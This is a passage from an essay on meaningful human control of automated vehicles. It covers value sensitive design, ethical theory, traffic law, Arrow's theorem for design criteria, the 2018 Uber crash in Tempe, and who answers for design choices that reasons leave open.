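Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, argue that manufacturers have no authority to program cars to break traffic rules, because the rules have indirect democratic approval and the public does not control the manufacturers. A designer who programs cars to commit a common traffic offence has in effect legalised it without the public's approval.

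Authority is separate from the six premises, since the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. A carmaker could be right that overtaking is better and still not be entitled to impose it on other road users. A legislature may be entitled to forbid crossing even where crossing would do no harm. Sometimes no answer is right until someone decides. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but somebody has to choose, and once they have, everyone has good reason to comply.

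### Moral theory

An ethical theory might supply the premises about people, kind of reason and priority, but value sensitive design has never adopted one. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two leading proponents, Friedman and Hendry, explain this by saying that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They instead offer designers a list of 13 values, including human welfare, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. The list covers both the cyclist's welfare and the passenger's autonomy but does not rank them.

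The philosopher Manders-Huits objected in 2010 that value sensitive design cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren agree in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). Friedman and colleagues had suggested that some values are universal and that this could guide design. Jacobs and Huldtgren reply that even if everybody holds a value, it does not follow that they should. Philosophers call this inference the naturalistic fallacy.

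They therefore want designers to commit themselves to an ethical theory, and consider three types:

- General principles, such as the utilitarian one or Kant's categorical imperative, are often too abstract to determine what to do in a particular case.
- Reasoning from settled cases needs a norm that identifies the similarities that matter. A car behind a cyclist is like a car behind a parked lorry, which most people would let it go round, but also like a car behind a slow lorry, which many would not.
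- Mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, hold unless they conflict with an equal or stronger obligation. Kantians and utilitarians can often agree on these even though they justify them differently.

Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend mid-level principles, but they mention the criticism that people vary greatly in how they rank, specify and balance these principles. Jacobs and Huldtgren also let designers choose among several theories. Two designers could follow this advice and still adopt different priority premises, and each would then have to defend their choice of theory.

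Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, raises a further problem for theories with several fundamental values. One framework for care robots, for example, treats attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as fundamental. Suppose one robot lifts patients more competently and another responds better to their discomfort. Both qualities matter under the framework, but it has no common measure or ranking for them, so it does not settle the conflict as the designers hoped.

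A theory with a single fundamental value, such as utilitarianism, avoids this problem in principle, but many people reject it. Designers therefore seem to have to choose between a theory that people with different outlooks can accept, which will tend to leave the priority premise open, and a theory that settles the premise, which many of the people affected will have reason to dispute. Baum and colleagues expect such disagreement to last, citing what the political philosopher John Rawls called the "burdens of judgment", the sources of disagreement among people who reason carefully and in good faith.

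A utilitarian with good arguments need not give up the theory because others are unconvinced. But a cyclist who rejects utilitarianism can reasonably ask why it should determine how cars behave on a public road, and the theory's truth would be only part of an answer. Jacobs and Huldtgren also argue, more modestly, that naming a theory at the start lets other people see which moral assumptions shaped the design.

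### Law

Traffic law avoids part of this difficulty, because people who disagree about ethics may still accept a rule from a legislature they helped to elect. It also gives some guidance on priority. Mecacci and colleagues describe three conditions under which human drivers may break a traffic rule. The drivers must be avoiding a substantial risk that they cannot reasonably avoid by legal means, the violation must be no more serious than necessary, and they must be able and willing to explain themselves to a public institution, such as a court.

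A driver who swerves over a solid line to miss a child can meet these conditions, but the passenger in the cyclist case cannot, because being late for a meeting is not a substantial risk. The law therefore provides much of the priority premise as well as the ban, and this is probably the best support for *Follow*.

Supporters of *Overtake* could look for a risk that would justify crossing. Mecacci and colleagues mention that drivers stuck behind an automated car keeping to a low speed limit may attempt dangerous manoeuvres, and drivers stuck behind a car following a cyclist might do the same. But a court would ask whether there was a legal way to avoid this risk, and the car might be able to pull over and let the queue pass.

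But the law does not cover every choice. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has published guidelines that compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver when, for example, another car cuts in. Suryana and colleagues call such cases ethically straightforward, because everyone benefits from avoiding a collision. The guidelines do not help when one road user's gain is another's loss. Where the line is broken, the law may permit the car either to pass or to stay behind, without settling whether the passenger should make that choice.

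A second difficulty is that the law may be among the reasons to be weighed. In the supervision framework, for example, legal compliance is only one of three scores. Designers who treat the law this way cannot use it to decide how much weight it should have. To derive *Follow*, they have to add that a legal ban settles the matter regardless of the other reasons. This is a moral or political claim about the law, and people who live under unjust laws often have good reason to reject it.

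Mecacci and colleagues offer a reason to accept it for machines in particular. Cars may lack the moral sensitivity to judge when breaking a rule is justified, and it is unclear how they could answer in court for breaking one. This is a strong objection to cars that learn to speed only because human drivers do. It is weaker against *Overtake*, whose designers decide beforehand exactly when the car may cross and could explain that decision to a judge, though they would still have made it in place of the legislature.

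### Coherence

People who share no theory and have no clear law can still check whether their premises fit together. They can use the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and revising either until the two agree. Richardson similarly used coherence to choose among specifications.

Supporters of *Follow* believe that road markings bind drivers even when crossing them would harm nobody. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues judged that a car shows integrity by stopping at a red light even when no hazard is in sight, which fits this principle. Supporters of *Overtake* believe that a rule binds only when it protects someone. They therefore seem committed to letting the car drive through a red light at an empty junction, which many of them would find unacceptable. They could reply that a car usually cannot see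 far down the side roads, so the light may still protect someone. But if the junction is in open fields and the car can see every road for a kilometre, they must either accept that it may go through the light or limit their principle to road markings and explain why lights are different.

*Follow* has awkward cases too. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, supporters who would let the car cross the line to get round it have to explain why they make an exception for the tree but not for the cyclist. They might answer that the tree stops traffic altogether, whereas the cyclist only slows it down.

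Both sides can therefore make their premises coherent, though each may have to give something up. The test excludes careless premises, such as that a car may cross the line for its passenger's meeting but not to make way for an ambulance. But it is unlikely to leave only one coherent set, because people start from different judgements about the cases. Someone who sincerely thinks that cyclists do not belong on the road could have a coherent set of premises, and the cyclist would have no reason to accept them.

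### Agreement on requirements without agreement on values

The way people arrived at a premise might also justify it. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) object to designers who choose values on everyone's behalf or take them from a fixed list. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, they propose public deliberation among as many interested parties as possible. Their example is a drone that a humanitarian organisation used to carry medical supplies and blood samples between a city in the Peruvian Amazon and a remote village. Under their approach, the people who will live with such a drone help choose the values that guide its design.

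These people can accept the same design requirements while disagreeing about which values are relevant, how important those values are or how to understand them. This is an overlapping consensus, an idea van de Poel borrows from Rawls. Each person then has a different argument for the same conclusion.

*Follow*, *Overtake* and *Ask* all require the same following distance, the same clear lane and the same side gap of 1.5 m. A cyclist might accept the side gap because it feels safe, a carmaker because it reduces the risk of lawsuits, and a policymaker because treating injured cyclists is expensive. They could adopt the requirement without settling whose reasons matter most.

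But this consensus doesn't cover a solid line beside an empty lane, where the three designs conflict. It may also be fragile, because people who agree for different reasons can stop agreeing when circumstances change. If a new law protected carmakers from lawsuits, the carmaker would lose its reason for leaving 1.5 m, but the cyclist would still have a reason to want that gap.

The fairness of deliberation also depends on who takes part. Powerful parties may neglect marginalised groups and future generations, as Van de Poel warns they may in bargaining. Cenci and Cawthorne cite a review which found that many value sensitive design projects did not identify their stakeholders accurately. They conclude that the values behind these projects often came from designers, funders or ready-made lists.

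Even researchers who want to include stakeholders may find it hard. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues developed a method for stakeholder workshops and applied it to an app for people with COPD, a chronic lung disease. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and may advise the patient to contact a doctor. The researchers first consulted two patients, a general practitioner, a practice assistant and a pharmacist. But the pilot workshop for identifying values had only three participants, all from the researchers' own institute and chosen because they were available. The pilot was a test of the method, so the researchers did not treat its results as a guide to the right values. A carmaker that chose participants by availability would have a poor basis for its premises.

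The app also affects people whom workshop organisers could easily overlook. If it often sends patients to the doctor as a precaution, it adds to the pressure on healthcare, and people with other illnesses may wait longer. If it sends patients too late, their health suffers. Ziegfeld and colleagues say that specifying values includes ranking them as well as making them concrete, so workshop participants have to address this conflict, and the result may depend on whether anyone speaks for the other patients.

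Kozlovski suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when several designs are defensible, the people affected should be the ones who commit to one. For a social media feed, this could mean the company, each user or society at large, depending on how far the effects reach. For the car, the rule counts against *Ask*, since crossing the line affects the cyclist and any oncoming drivers as well as the passenger. But to apply the rule, organisers have to decide who is affected enough to take part, which is very close to deciding whose reasons count, so they already need something like the premise about people. Allowing people who were left out to challenge the result later, as Baum and colleagues recommend for instructions to AI agents, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

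### When the criteria go round in a circle

Suppose a well-chosen group has agreed on three criteria for the car and on how each criterion ranks the three designs:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | *Follow* | *Overtake* | *Ask* |
| Timeliness | *Overtake* | *Ask* | *Follow* |
| The passenger's control | *Ask* | *Follow* | *Overtake* |

These rankings are plausible. *Ask* comes last for safety because oncoming traffic moves closer while the passenger decides. *Overtake* comes last for control because a passenger may be able to take over from a waiting car, but cannot undo a manoeuvre the car has already begun.

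The group might decide to prefer whichever design does better on most criteria. *Follow* beats *Overtake* on safety and control, *Overtake* beats *Ask* on safety and timeliness, and *Ask* beats *Follow* on timeliness and control. Each design loses to one of the others, so none is best by this rule.

Whoever sets the order of comparison can then choose the winner, because the design left out of the first comparison always wins. If the group compares *Follow* with *Overtake* first, for example, it ends up with *Ask*. Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third produces a tie, with six points for each design.

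The problem is not peculiar to majority rule. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, which Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, restate for design criteria. If there are at least two criteria and three designs, no method of combining the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

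- Unrestricted scope: the method works however the criteria rank the designs, and always produces a complete overall ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every criterion ranks one design above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence: the overall ranking of two designs depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dominance: no single criterion determines the overall ranking whatever the others may be.

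Majority rule meets the last three conditions but fails the first, because it can produce a cycle.

Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether Arrow's theorem matters for design. Scott and Antonsson argued that engineers combine criteria, not voters' preferences, and that Arrow's conditions are unreasonable for criteria. The philosopher Maarten Franssen replied that the two problems have the same structure and that the conditions are reasonable if interpreted correctly. Jacobs and colleagues think the theorem applies both to combining criteria and to combining team members' opinions, since a design team may have to do both.

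Someone who agrees with Franssen about the structure can still think that different conditions are negotiable for people and for criteria. A dictator among people is objectionable because the others have a right to be heard, but criteria such as timeliness have no such right. A team that thinks safety comes first could therefore drop non-dominance, let safety decide and build *Follow*. But if safety always decides, the team has to choose *Follow* even when it prevents only one crash in a billion trips and makes every passenger ten minutes late.

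The other conditions differ in how easily a team could give them up:

- Unrestricted scope is reasonable to drop when the criteria happen to line up well. Suppose the team is choosing a side gap of 1 m, 1.5 m or 2 m. Timeliness favours the smallest, the cyclist's comfort the largest, and a legal recommendation the middle one, and each criterion likes a gap less the further it is from its favourite. The middle gap then beats each of the others by two criteria to one. No ordering of the three cars works like this, because the middle option would never be any criterion's last choice, and each car comes last on one criterion.
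- The team could also give up the demand for a complete ranking. It might set a minimum for each criterion and accept any design that meets them all. That requires no exchange rate between safety and time, but may leave the team with three acceptable cars or none.
- Independence is harder to give up safely. Jacobs and colleagues describe a team that scores three designs out of five on production yield, safety, controllability and revenue. Design A wins with 14 points, against 13 for B and 11 for C. If the team instead gives three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst, B wins with 9 points, against 8 for A and 7 for C. The designs are the same, and only the scoring has changed.
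- The Pareto principle is hardly worth dropping. If one car is better than another on every relevant criterion, there seems to be no reason to prefer the other.

A team can also avoid the theorem's result by using more than rankings. If it can measure how safe and how fast each car is, and say how many minutes of delay a given reduction in risk is worth, it can add up the scores. But this exchange rate is the priority premise in numerical form, so the team has to justify it before using it.

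The theorem rules out a general method that meets all four conditions, but one of the three cars may still be best, and a team may have a good argument in a particular case. People can also change their rankings after hearing one another's reasons. For a group of people, that is usually a better response to a cycle than letting one member decide.

### Which premises are empirical, moral or political?

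Only the premise about facts is mainly empirical, and it too involves some judgement. Researchers can measure how often a side gap of 0.7 m leads to a collision, but whether the car "endangers" the cyclist at that distance depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The premises about whose reasons count, which kinds of reasons count, and which reasons take priority are moral. Surveys can reveal considerations that designers have missed, but they can't establish which ones deserve priority. The premise about what counts as responding to a reason depends mostly on what the theory means by "tracking", so philosophers can clarify it without studying roads or consulting the public.

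The tolerance premise needs both empirical and moral support. Engineers can measure how often cars fail and doctors can describe the injuries, while moral argument can help establish how bad each kind of failure is. But everyone on the road has to live with the same limit on failures, including people who would have chosen a stricter one, so setting it is also a political decision.

The question of authority is political, and it becomes pressing when moral argument leaves several defensible answers. A legislature that requires *Follow* must show that it was entitled to make one rule for everyone, but it does not have to prove that every supporter of *Overtake* is mistaken. A carmaker that adopts *Overtake* on its own initiative would find it much harder to show that it was entitled to decide for everyone.

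## Does this openness leave the requirement empty?

Suppose a carmaker builds *Overtake* because its customers hate waiting behind cyclists. When a regulator asks whether the car is under meaningful human control, the company says yes, citing the reasons the car responds to, such as the cyclist's safety and travellers' interest in avoiding delay. A rival that builds *Follow*, perhaps because it is cheaper to program, also says yes, citing other reasons. It seems a company can pick whichever design is convenient and then claim to have met the requirement, which would make the requirement empty.

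Critics have long complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague. Ekelhof objected in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She thinks abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which soldiers have to apply them. Calvert adds in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2025) that researchers' interpretations seem to be diverging.

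Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, considers generic calls for control unhelpful because people want control for different purposes, which need different arrangements. She distinguishes five:

- Safety: a human should be wherever tests show that this prevents the most harm.
- Responsibility and accountability: somebody has to answer for failures, and even an arbitrary assignment may do if it is clear.
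- Morality and dignity: if being killed by a machine violates human dignity, a person has to make the final decision to kill.
- Democratic engagement and consent: the people affected need to understand enough to object, as when a prisoner challenges a parole algorithm.
- Institutional stability: the mere appearance of control may be enough. A carmaker might keep a human backup who makes the car no safer, because pedestrians then trust it more.

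Davidovic leaves open whether the last of these is a good reason for human control. A company that acted on it would be doing what the critics fear, and might be hard to catch. According to Van de Poel, there are currently no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended, so it is hard to judge whether "privacy by design" protects privacy as promised. "Control by design" could likewise be adopted only for show.

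### One requirement for many machines

Defenders can reply that the account is vague because it has to cover very different machines. Kozlovski calls the account "domain neutral". The tracing condition, for example, requires someone to understand what the system can do, but does not specify whether this means knowing how it usually behaves or how it works internally. Some surgical robots copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, and the surgeon can override the robot at any time. Requiring this much control over every machine would rule out self-driving cars.

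Researchers can fill in the requirement's details for each field. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, does this for weapons. Calvert describes their approach as writing "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states what human control the weapon needs.

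This is a good defence of vagueness in a general theory, and it explains why a surgical robot and a car may need different designs. But it does not explain why the requirement leaves open the choice between *Follow* and *Overtake*, which are designs for the same car on the same road.

### Three possible verdicts

A requirement can exclude many designs without selecting one. For example, a rule that people must be able to escape from a burning building leaves architects plenty of freedom, but it forbids locking the only exit.

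To find out how much the tracking condition excludes, one can take all its adequate specifications in a given situation and check a design against each of them. There are three possible verdicts:

- The design fails every specification. It is then not under meaningful human control, whichever specification one prefers.
- The design passes every specification. It then responds to the relevant reasons in this situation, and nobody has to settle the dispute between the specifications first.
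- The design passes some and fails others. The verdict then depends on a premise that the tracking condition does not contain.

The test works best when applied to one kind of situation at a time. At a solid line beside an empty lane, no car can satisfy both *Follow* and *Overtake*. But if a lorry is approaching, *Follow*, *Overtake* and *Ask* all require the car to stay behind the cyclist, so a car that pulls out fails all three.

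How often people would disagree is an empirical question. For weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) compares rival concepts such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and finds that disputes are mostly about borderline cases. But the requirement would still be close to empty if the only designs that failed every specification were ones nobody would build.

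### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a human operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted the movement of objects. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and usually assigned it a goal. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no explicit goal, but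 the software could still predict from their movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

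By then the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was roughly 22 m from her. The software allowed braking of at most 7 m/s², so the car would have needed about 19.3²/(2 × 7) ≈ 27 m to stop. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

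It is hard to find an adequate specification that this design meets. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crossings to give way to vehicles, which Uber might have cited, but it also requires drivers to exercise "due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". The design obviously fails if Herzberg's reasons count. Counting only the reasons of the car's makers and operators would not help, because Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

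A defender could say that the "system" includes the operator as well as the software. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. But the operator had looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked the video recordings of her at work. So the car and its operator together did not reliably respond to pedestrians either.

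After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it allowed for jaywalkers and retained an object's earlier positions. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. In this situation, the new version meets every specification that the old one failed. The tracking condition can therefore distinguish between the two versions without determining what a car should do behind a cyclist.

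Nobody needs a theory of meaningful human control to condemn a car that runs people over, and ordinary safety engineering would have been enough to condemn this one. But the tracking condition also applies before anyone is hurt. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, yet even that record would not show that they responded properly to jaywalkers, just as the image classifier's good results did not show that it could recognise a husky.

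### When only some specifications approve

When the car behind the cyclist faces a solid line and an empty lane, *Follow*, *Overtake* and *Ask* each meet only their own specification. A company that claims its car is under meaningful human control therefore also has to specify whose reasons the car responds to, and in what order of priority.

A company may be able to choose among adequate specifications, but it cannot switch between them afterwards to excuse whatever its car did. Suppose the car crosses solid lines at random, on half the occasions when it could do so safely. When it waits, the company cites the policymaker's ban, and when it crosses, the company cites the delay. Each act has a respectable defence, but both reasons were present whether the car waited or crossed, so it responds to neither and fails all three specifications.

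This openness still allows a developer to choose the most convenient design. Van de Poel's values hierarchy makes that choice visible, even if the designers never wrote down their values, because it can also be built from the bottom up, by taking a design requirement and asking what it is for. Uber's one-second delay, for example, was meant to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The next question is who would protect a pedestrian during that second, and Uber relied on the operator to do so. A regulator who had gone through these steps before the crash could have asked how Uber made sure that the operator was watching.

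This works only if somebody outside the company can see the requirements and has the power to object. A company could also draw up a flattering hierarchy after finishing the design, so regulators need to test what the car does as well as read the documents.

### Who answers for a choice that the reasons left open?

If several options are defensible and somebody picks one, other people may reasonably want an explanation. Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for the tracing condition, which is supposed to ensure that someone is responsible. He distinguishes three senses of responsibility, using the example of Herbert, who makes the final hiring decisions at a company. Herbert hires Abigail and rejects April, who complains of ethnic discrimination. A panel that finds Herbert responsible could mean any of these:

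- Accountability: Herbert deserves blame, because he had enough knowledge and control.
- Answerability: Herbert is the person who can explain or justify the decision.
- Attributability: the decision expresses Herbert's own values, and so shows what kind of person he is.

Suppose Herbert rejects April on the recommendation of accredited software that doesn't explain its recommendations and is biased against Black women. He is not directly responsible in any of the three senses, because he had no way of knowing about the bias, he can only pass on the recommendation, and the recommendation reflects none of his values. An obvious remedy is to require the software to include reasons with its recommendations.

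Kozlovski thinks this is often useful but not enough when the reasons do not determine the choice. He imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. When the user questions it, the planner denies that creaminess is better than sweetness, or that soft fruits are better than crunchy ones. It agrees that the pear's sweetness was a reason to choose the pear, but repeats that it chose the banana for its creaminess. The user is baffled, because the creaminess shows that the banana was an acceptable choice but not why the planner preferred it to the pear.

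The same gap is more serious when a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the system cites A's age or number of children, the doctor still can't justify the decision to B, who has other factors in their favour. If the designers included a method for settling such cases, the doctor needs to know which trade-offs it makes.

Kozlovski thinks accountability is the easiest of the three to secure, because it mainly requires showing that the decision did not rest on bad reasons, such as April's ethnicity. But Davidovic thinks it sometimes also requires knowing why the decision was A *rather than* B. Attributability is also at risk. A doctor who sees that either patient would have been a reasonable choice may find no grounds to contest the recommendation, and so may accept a decision that is hardly her own.

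If the reasons really do not favour A over B, nobody can truthfully explain why A was the better choice, including a doctor deciding without a computer. One could object that asking for an explanation is therefore asking too much, but the doctor could explain the procedure. She might tell B that both patients had strong claims and that, in such cases, the hospital gives the organ to whoever has waited longer. This justifies the outcome only if the rule is a good one, so someone has to answer for the rule.

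### From the machine's choice to the designer's

Kozlovski writes about what machines choose and recommend, but one can extend his argument to how designers choose specifications. Suppose a cyclist asks why a car crossed a solid line to pass her, and the company replies that passing avoided a delay. Like citing the banana's creaminess, this reply shows only that *Overtake* had something in its favour, but so did *Follow*. A proper answer would explain what *Follow* would have protected and why the company rejected it, or admit that the reasons left both options open and the company had to pick one.

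It matters who gives this answer. After the Tempe crash, people asked whether to blame the operator, the engineers, the legislators who had allowed the tests, or Uber. The operator could answer for not watching the road, but hardly for the decision to delay braking by a second. Kozlovski argues that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming a safety driver or a software engineer. The person named needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act. Davidovic allows that a clear but arbitrary assignment may be enough, which is more plausible for deciding who pays compensation than who deserves blame.

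On the extended argument, at least one person should know which other adequate specifications were available and accept responsibility for rejecting them. This could be difficult in a large organisation such as Uber's self-driving division, which had more than 1,000 employees. The engineer who enters the figure of 150 m may not know that anyone considered *Follow*, and the manager who rejected it may not know what 150 m means on the road.

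### Decisions that belong to legislators

Someone who can explain a choice perfectly may still not have been entitled to make it. Mecacci and colleagues discuss three strategies from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids for helping automated cars and people share the road. Cars could imitate human drivers, people could be made to behave more like automated cars (with speed limiters, for example), or human drivers could take over in difficult situations. Imitating human drivers shifts authority from legislators to designers, because cars that copy speeding drivers weaken the speed limit without a vote to change it.

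Designers can also change the effect of a law without breaking it. Mecacci and colleagues expect pedestrians to learn that automated cars are good at stopping, and perhaps to start crossing wherever they like. A car that revved its engine or edged forward might discourage them. Every adequate specification requires a car to try to avoid someone already in the road, but specifications can differ on whether it should stop for someone waiting at the kerb away from a crossing. Arizona's legislature gave vehicles priority away from crossings. If every automated car stopped anyway, carmakers would in practice have given pedestrians priority instead, though many people might welcome this.

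Designers can also gain authority because nobody else uses it. The NTSB found that federal policy provided no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash. Uber was left to decide how its software treated pedestrians outside crossings, subject only to the general duty of care.

Legislators cannot set every distance and threshold, but they can decide the priorities and leave the numbers to engineers. Where the law doesn't cover a situation, a carmaker still has to program the car to do something. The company can at least tell the regulator which specification it chose, and change the software if the legislature later decides otherwise.
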